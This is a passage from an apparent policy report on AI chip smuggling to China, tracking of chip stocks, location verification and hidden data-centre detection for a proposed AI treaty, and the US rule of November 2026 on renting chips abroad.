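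The conversion doesn't work for every server. The 917 servers in the Singapore case cost only about $110,000 each, and Singapore's authorities do not claim that all of them held Nvidia chips. Computing power also varies by chip generation. By Epoch AI's figures, 400 A100s are equivalent to 126 H100s, while one B200, a Blackwell chip, is equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions where they are available and the $35,000 price elsewhere. The last column assumes, as before, that one H100 performs about 3.5 x 10^21 useful FLOP in a hundred days.

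| Case | What the figure measures | H100-equivalents | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s allegedly exported to China | 126 | 4 x 10^23 |
| Earthmade, one order | $7.6 million of servers allegedly sent to China | 216 | 7 x 10^23 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 chips that reached China, per the plea deal | 1,776 | 6 x 10^24 |
| Earthmade, all orders | Over $300 million of servers allegedly sent to China | about 8,500 | 3 x 10^25 |
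| Super Micro, spring 2025 | At least $510 million of servers allegedly sent to China | 14,500 to 29,000 | 5 x 10^25 to 10^26 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count | 111,000 | 4 x 10^26 |
| Super Micro, all orders | $2.5 billion of servers sold to Company-1 | 141,000 | 5 x 10^26 |

The range for spring 2025 depends on which chips were shipped. If they were all H100s, $510 million bought about 14,500 of them. If half were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes for the case as a whole, it bought the equivalent of 29,000 H100s, which would be enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. The shipments took about three weeks. Nobody has alleged that a single developer received all the chips, and the Justice Department refers to "customers" in China.

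A buyer who kept Lui's 27 servers together could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about four and a half months. Reaching 10^26 FLOP with the same chips would take more than 35 years.

### How many chips got through

Nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that figure to account for claims that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it on the assumption that the public learns of about a quarter of all diversion, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

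The second method starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI estimated that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and multiplied that number by the chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. After adjusting for chips that bypass these sellers, it reached a median of 700,000. The two methods combined give a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

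The estimate's range deserves more weight than its median. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up about 90% of the allegations in Epoch AI's list, and no court has ruled on either. The assumption about undetected smuggling is based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

Other estimates overlap with this one but aren't fully independent of it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S*, 2025). Its researchers also found 132 Chinese listings for banned chips and calculated that these implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though they called the data patchy and probably unreliable (CNAS, 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work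 into 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI modelled its black-market method on CNAS's, so a mistake in that method could affect all three estimates.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If all the servers held AI chips, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 90,000 chips at $35,000 each. Some of the gap may instead come from differences in how the two countries classify goods. In shipping records that openly list the chips, C4ADS found only 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total.

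In 2024, Belfield thought diversion was insignificant, which was reasonable at the time because the think tank's analysis in late 2023 had also found little of it. The later estimates are much closer to the 100,000 to 1 million H100s that Scher and colleagues suggested.

Chinese companies could also buy some American chips openly. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the export rules. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's release in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence. Together they had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, a third of the median estimate for smuggled chips. The United States now considers licences for the H20 and the much stronger H200 case by case. China discourages its companies from buying them but made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026, according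 to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

The H20's price helps explain why people bought smuggled chips when a legal one was available. Buying enough H20s to match the computing power of one H100 cost about $82,000, while an H100 from the manufacturer cost $35,000. Even at twice the manufacturer's price, a smuggled H100 was cheaper for training, although the H20 is better at running finished models than this comparison suggests.

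### Why so few people checked

Smuggled chips sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so Lui's $7.6 million order could have sold for $11 million to $15 million. A broker who lost one shipment in four to customs would still make a profit of about 12% at the lower resale price and 50% at the higher one, before shipping and bribes. Actual losses may well be smaller, because investigators often discover a scheme after the chips have left.

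Prison is a stronger deterrent. The main export-control charge in these cases carries up to 20 years, but American prosecutors have to catch the broker first, and many brokers live abroad. Chinese law doesn't prohibit selling the chips inside China.

A manufacturer gets paid no matter who ends up with the server, and a salesperson who asks too many questions may lose the order to a competitor. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say executives deceived their own company's compliance staff to get orders approved. The company had broken export rules before, according to Gerut (2026).

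Manufacturers check some sales. Nvidia told CRN that its checks stopped the would-be smugglers in a case involving a Thai company (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). But an inspection isn't always enough to prevent smuggling. A broker who used the name William arranged a $120 million order so large that Nvidia had to inspect the installation in person. Epoch AI still includes his 2,400 chips in its list of smuggling cases.

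Sellers could usefully check whether a buyer has enough electricity. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, $2.5 billion of servers would need roughly 140 megawatts, perhaps less with newer chips. The indictment alleges that Company-1 could neither store nor use what it bought. A seller who asked to see Company-1's data centre and electricity contract would have had good reason to refuse the order.

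Governments in transit countries also had little reason to look for smuggled chips. Malaysia wanted data centres, and the restrictions protected American security more than its own. Companies there could import AI chips without a permit and, until July 2025, re-export them without one. Malaysia began requiring re-export permits under American pressure, after Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2026 its trade minister was still urging Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian customers, The Rakyat Post reports. Singapore's charges in the Aperia case are for lying to suppliers and handling the proceeds, which are crimes under Singaporean law regardless of American export rules.

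The permit rule has made some difference. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October, which the smugglers had declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials link both shipments to one network, and seizures from it total just over $25 million across at least five cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is less than 1% of the $3.2 billion gap in the trade statistics for the previous two years.

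### What would differ under a treaty

In all these cases, one country tried to keep chips out of a very large market whose government didn't help and, by several accounts, often ignored the smuggling. If China joined MIRI's treaty, the world's main market for smuggled chips would come under the treaty's rules, and the Chinese police would have a duty to close it. A haven would probably be a smaller country without dozens of established dealers. If China stayed out, officials enforcing the treaty would face roughly the situation American officials face now, but with help from more countries.

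The draft would also remove the easiest step in the scheme. Lui could allegedly ship to Malaysia because the sale needed no licence. The draft would normally allow such a sale only to a member. A broker could still lie about who was buying, but someone would have to account for the chips long after the sale. An inspector who asked to see the chips running would detect replicas that fool an auditor in a warehouse.

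However, demand might be stronger in a haven. China had legal H20s and its own chips, yet smuggling grew when the legal supply shrank. The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of banned chips in China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was blocked. A developer in a haven would have no legal supply. If it believed it was about to build the most powerful technology in the world, it might pay far more than double.

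A haven would also have to gather the chips in one place. Much of the Chinese market consists of small orders, such as the 200 or 300 chips at a time that one dealer described to the New York Times. But a haven would need only one supplier on the scale of Company-1, which bought several times the hardware needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP through orders placed over about two years.

American export controls may still slow China down even if a third of its computing power is smuggled, but a treaty could withstand far less smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled computing power is only about 3% of the world's stock. A single developer with that much hardware could still perform 2 x 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days, which is above the limit in every published draft treaty.

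These chips would make the limit hard to verify even if China joined. China would have to declare hundreds of thousands of chips that sellers' records list as being in Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan, and American inspectors would have no reliable list to check its declaration against.

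## How many AI chips can be accounted for, and how small a hidden data centre can be

Nobody has published a full inventory of the world's AI chips. The closest thing to one is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that works from public information. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google and other designers have delivered, mainly from their reported revenue. It then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' reports and news of large purchases.

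Using these data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could name the owner of 15.7 million of them, or 78%. In a separate project, it searched permits, company documents and satellite images for large AI data centres. The ones it found hold about 3 million chips, or 15% of the stock.

Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, together they could break the limit in every published draft treaty. Hiding them all in one place would be very hard because the site would draw about 1,000 megawatts.

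These figures are rough. The total is almost the same as the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by the end of 2025, so it may measure computing power rather than individual chips. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had inflated the category of other owners by about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is about the whole quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

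The stock has also grown since then. According to Epoch AI, shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, or a tenth of the earlier world total.

### From an owner to an address

An inspector can know that Microsoft owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI doesn't try to work out which country each chip is in, and the largest American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's count also includes chips that haven't reached a data centre, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months between sale and operation, which means about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The other 4 million were somewhere between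 the factory and the data centre, where it would be hard to tell whether a missing shipment had been stolen or was late.

The company that owns a chip may not be the one using it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they train on, and the dataset lists those chips under the cloud companies. In Malaysia, some companies rent space for their own chips in buildings run by someone else. An analyst told The Straits Times (*Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026) that the operator of such a building may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power.

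The 85% of the world's chips that Epoch AI did not locate are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites, and Google and Microsoft presumably know where their own chips are. If a treaty required owners to declare their hardware, a handful of companies could supply most of the missing addresses within weeks. Inspectors would have far more trouble with unidentified owners and false entries. A smuggled chip probably appears in the total, since its maker sold it to somebody, but under the wrong buyer's name. Even a well-known owner's numbers may be inconsistent, as in Megaspeed's case.

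### Following a new chip

Koopmanschap and Barten split chip tracking, often discussed as one job, into two jobs for inspectors: following new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, and finding the chips that companies sold before anyone was keeping records. The authors expect today's tools to be good enough for the first job, because so few factories make the chips.

A record would start at the factory. Each chip would get an identity number, and inspectors would log it through fabrication, testing and packaging. They could compare the number of processors that enter the packaging plant with the number of finished chips that leave it, and check both against the memory makers' deliveries. If the records did not match, treaty members could halt production until somebody explained the difference. A secret factory isn't a realistic way around this at present, because a plant that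 can make frontier chips is too large and complex to build unnoticed.

After that, a registry would record every sale. The maker would enter the server company as the new owner, the server company would enter its customer, and so on, so that one named party would always be responsible for the chip. Today the companies keep these records themselves. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

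A registry is useful only if its entries are accurate, so someone also has to check the buyer. An inspector can ask before the sale whether the company has a suitable building and enough electricity, and can count the chips on site after delivery. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company that knows when inspectors will come can move things before they arrive, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this by visiting at very short notice. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly had enough warning to set up thousands of replicas.

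Visiting every data centre often enough would take a lot of inspectors, so several researchers want chips to report their own location between visits.

### Timing a reply

The usual proposal for checking a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server, because the chip's owner could falsify any location it reported. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key (a secret code stored inside the chip) and returns the signed number. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so that time limits how far away the chip can be.

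Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. The message has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 150 km x delay in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. Light travels only about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so 400 km is a more realistic maximum. A chip in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 km from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply, or 38 by fibre, however good the equipment, so it couldn't reply fast enough to pass for a chip in Kuala Lumpur.

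A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the cable may take a detour or the network may be busy. Each millisecond the chip spends signing its reply also adds 150 km to the possible distance. Servers in several places can narrow the area down, since the chip must be within range of all of them. Even so, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the southern tip of Malaysia, or Hong Kong from Shenzhen.

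The private key is the weakest part of the scheme. An earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), warns that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake the chip's location. A small computer near the trusted server could reply in place of a chip on another continent. According to the study, chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method.

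A chip that doesn't respond to a location check might be broken, switched off, in a crate or running in a haven with no outside connection. An inspector would have to go to its last known address. If the chip wasn't there, the inspector could at least use the registry to find out who had to explain its absence. Location checks also don't show what a chip is computing or for whom. Chips that a developer rented in an approved data centre would pass every check, whatever the developer used them for.

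### What the United States, Nvidia and Malaysia have done

The United States may soon require some form of chip tracking. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act had not become law as of early December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

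The legislation may require less than its name suggests. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, read the committee's March version and found that the Commerce Department could choose among about four kinds of security mechanism. One is checking a chip's location by timed signal, but periodic audits at the customer's site would also satisfy the law. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. ZDNet Korea reports that this version doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and that the department could waive some rules if they threatened American competitiveness. Eastland reports that the text changed little in the final negotiations.

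The passage Rehman quotes applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. If that wording is kept, chips already in a foreign data centre would apparently be exempt from the requirement while they stayed there.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026)).

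Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to install its location-tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Nvidia announced the requirement on 30 November, three days before its chief executive faced a Senate hearing. The software was optional when Nvidia first described it in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

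Fleet Intelligence is a program on the customer's servers that sends readings to an Nvidia service. It judges location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It works with the H100's generation and the next two, but only the newer two can prove their identity cryptographically (TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026)). Nvidia therefore has to rely more on what the customer's server reports for H100s, which feature in most of the smuggling cases.

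The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far, about half a percent of the world's stock. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It hasn't given a starting date for the requirement either. Companies that buy chips for their own use aren't neoclouds, so a broker posing as one of these companies might avoid the software.

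On 12 November 2026, Johari said Malaysia would legally require data centres to disclose who operates them, where they are, how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them. The country has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 are running, so the government could plausibly visit them all. The bill should reach parliament in 2027. Johari said disclosure would cover only GPUs under American export controls. That suits Washington but would leave a treaty body without figures for Chinese chips.

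Electricity readings are a good way to catch an empty data centre. A company that declares 10,000 H100s but uses almost no power has clearly put them somewhere else. Operators will also have to pay for electrical capacity they reserve but don't use, which makes the deception more expensive.

Power consumption is a poor way to count chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily draws its rated power. At those ratings, chips drawing 7 megawatts could be 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, and by Epoch AI's conversion the B200s would have about 17,500 H100-equivalents of computing power. An operator could also remove a few hundred chips from a site of that size without noticeably changing the bill. Inspectors would need to know the chips' models and serial numbers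 and check them in person, and Johari hasn't said whether the law will provide for either.

### Searching for chips that nobody declared

These measures do little about the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of 2025. Most would enter a treaty's records when their owners declared them, but the rest would remain a problem even if members tracked every new chip perfectly. With a good registry, though, members would need to search for undeclared chips only once, because no new chips could go unrecorded.

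Satellites are the obvious tool for this search because using them requires nobody's permission. Flying aircraft over a country requires access to its airspace, and obtaining electricity records requires the cooperation of its power companies. A haven would be unlikely to grant either. A haven that hosted training openly would have no reason to hide its data centre, but it might well prefer to build in secret if members threatened it with sanctions or military force, as MIRI's draft allows.

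A data centre can be recognised from above mostly by its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Such a building needs cooling towers or large chillers of a kind that normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same rooftop equipment as a hotel or a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

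The table gives their findings for sites that nobody has deliberately hidden. The run sizes are based on the same per-chip estimate as those in the earlier tables.

| H100-equivalents | Power | How easy the site is to find | 100-day run (FLOP) | Proposed bans it would break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Easy, and difficult to conceal | 3.5 x 10^26 | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | 3.5 x 10^25 | 10^24 and 10^25 |
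| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder, as it resembles many ordinary buildings | 3.5 x 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign from outside | 3.5 x 10^23 | Only MIRI's 10^23 limit on further training of finished models |

Smaller data centres are harder to identify by their electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, which analysts could check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses also use about that much. Even a steady load of 10 megawatts might belong to a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. A data centre that ran on its own generator wouldn't appear in the power company's records.

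Other methods help less with a search. A training cluster sends most of its data between its own chips, so outsiders see little unusual internet traffic. Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even underground, but only if somebody already suspects the site and places them nearby. Whistleblowers might do better, though a smaller site has fewer employees who could talk.

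The 10-megawatt floor comes from a single open-source study. Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts in the test and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the method's limit could lie anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, with sharper images and informants. But nobody in the test was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors couldn't rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

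### What a developer could train below the floor

A data centre with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, could perform about 3.5 x 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. That is 35 times the limit in MIRI's draft and 3.5 times the 10^25 limit in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, which the same data centre would need almost eight years to reach.

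Those two plans also limit how fast a cluster may run, whatever its owner does with it. *A Narrow Path* bans clusters above 10^19 operations a second, which is about the speed of 10,000 H100s (9.9 x 10^18 at their peak 16-bit rate). The ban starts at about the size that satellites can find. But the plan also requires a licence from 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s, and inspectors could not spot an unlicensed cluster of that size from above.

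MIRI's limit is the hardest to enforce by searching for hidden data centres, since a run that breaks it needs only about 290 chips. Its drafters mostly intend to enforce it by other means. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of looking for secret data centres, partly because a developer could split a run among many sites. They give a cluster of 5,000 chips as an example of what might be used in such a run.

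If a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP to train, its developer could split the necessary 29,000 H100s among three buildings, each drawing slightly less than the 10-megawatt floor. The run would take about a hundred days if the links between the buildings didn't slow it much. Satellites might miss all three buildings. The $900 million chip purchase would be easier to notice than the buildings, provided someone had recorded who bought the chips.

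## Renting chips abroad: Chinese developers in Southeast Asia and the US rule of November 2026

Chinese AI companies have rented chips in Southeast Asia for several years, which is the closest thing to an AI haven that exists. American rules limited the chips they could have in China, so they moved part of their computing to countries with looser rules. Renting meant they didn't have to buy, ship or hide chips, and unlike smuggling, most of it appeared to be legal until November 2026.

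In a simple version of the arrangement, a company in Malaysia or Indonesia buys Nvidia servers, installs them in a local data centre and leases them to a developer in China. The servers stay where the buyer said they would be. The developer's engineers work from China, sending their code and training data over the internet, running the job and downloading the finished weights.

### Why renting seemed legal

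American export controls apply to goods, software and technology sent abroad. Shipping a server from California to Malaysia is an export, but a Chinese engineer who logs in to that server receives only computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, once said in official guidance that a company selling computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

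In October 2023, BIS extended its controls to advanced chips sent to a third country "for an entity" based in China or Macau. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore no longer buy the chips freely. But BIS didn't mention Malaysian companies that bought chips for themselves and rented them to Chinese ones. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), such rentals appeared lawful, at least as the government enforced the rules. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of American AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies.

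BIS now denies that this gap ever existed. It argues that "for an entity" always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS advises companies that sold chips to such data centres without a licence to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the bureau's claims about past rentals as contestable.

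They also fit badly with what BIS did at the time. WilmerHale notes that the bureau supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Michael Lawler, the congressman who introduced the bill, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS could reply that it needed the bill for customers who use less than half of a data centre. Still, a seller who read the guidance in 2024 would have had good reason to think rentals were allowed.

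### How much Chinese companies rent

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips rented abroad would provide about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, a summary of a Deutsche Welle report.

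Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about a third of the computing power in China at the end of 2025, so the total was around 2 million. If those 2 million are the 76% of Chinese companies' computing power that is not rented abroad, the rented part is roughly 630,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as smugglers had brought in. The true number is probably higher, because the stock inside China must have grown during 2026. The calculation also combines estimates from two organisations, which may not count the same things.

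Much of this capacity is in Malaysia. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses data centres in Johor, the state next to Singapore, and Alibaba's cloud business has six data centres in the country, three of them in Johor. UA.News attributes the region's popularity partly to cheap electricity and undersea cable connections. Megaspeed, which American officials suspect of passing chips to China, also rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region.

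These companies may use the chips for things other than training frontier models. Some probably run finished models for customers, and ByteDance has a huge video service to operate. But the owner of a rented cluster has little reason to care how the tenant uses it, and the tenant can switch from one use to another without moving any hardware.

Renting is also more attractive than smuggling. A tenant doesn't pay the black market's markup or risk losing a shipment to customs. If the tenant's needs change, it can let the lease expire.

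### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 15 January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

Its limits used total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's power. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 peaks at about 989.5 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which gives

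989.5 x 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

Eighteen close allies could have bought unlimited chips, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The United States would normally have refused to license sales to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country, including Malaysia, would have had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and could have as much as doubled it by making security commitments to Washington. Any one customer in those countries could have bought 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

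The allowances would have limited how many chips a host country could offer to rent. The rule also controlled exports of the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. According to the National Law Review, this would have limited Chinese customers' rentals. A Chinese tenant can train a model in Malaysia without shipping hardware, but it usually wants to bring the finished model back to China.

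Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, which industry and several American allies had protested. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the rule. The bureau told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, so the limits never took effect.

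BIS replaced them with a warning that a company supplying chips to a data centre that trained AI models for Chinese customers should treat this as a red flag, a sign of possible military or weapons use that it had to look into. If a foreign company trained a model that could support such uses, BIS might put the company on the Entity List, the American list of companies that need a licence to receive controlled goods, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning did not ban renting to Chinese developers.

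The uncertainty lasted until late 2026. That June, BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply companies based in China, wherever the chips were going. It also told legitimate data centre operators that they didn't have to stop using the chips they had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026).

### The rule of November 2026

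On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Policy Risk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists it as document 2026-23529 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, and it formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect before public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027.

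The central provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or later passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that the receiving data centre gives or will give companies from the listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s exceed this limit. The listed countries are Macau and 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by leasing through a subsidiary in Singapore.

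BIS tried to close the obvious ways around the limit. An operator can't stay under 12 million TPP by splitting its Chinese business among several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centers" that share work as a single system, even if they are linked only digitally. According to Holland & Knight, the limit also covers customers from unlisted countries who train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them.

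The limit still applies after the sale. Suppose a Thai company buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later leases them all to a Chinese developer. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the Thai company bought the chips second-hand and never imported anything.

Sellers must find out who the data centre's customers are and ask for the results of its customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wants to catch Chinese companies that reorganise or spin off a business to look non-Chinese. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, the law presumes the seller knows that someone in a listed country owns or controls a customer, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

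Data centres that already rent this much to companies from the listed countries must get a licence within 90 days, which works out to 17 February 2027. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. BIS will decide applications case by case, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that a website shows its users. The chips must do nothing else for the listed customers, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption looks useful for ByteDance, whose business depends on such systems. But the same chips can train a language model, and inspectors would have trouble telling from the outside which job they were doing.

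A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates now has a licence requirement too, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

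According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may impose penalties on them, which could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and additions to the Entity List. The threat of these penalties would give a host country a reason to care about a rule that mainly protects American interests.

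One large remaining gap is that the rule doesn't stop a Chinese developer from renting chips in the United States, because those chips have never been exported. American authorities could at least inspect the data centres involved and order their operators to stop such rentals.

### The government's case and its critics

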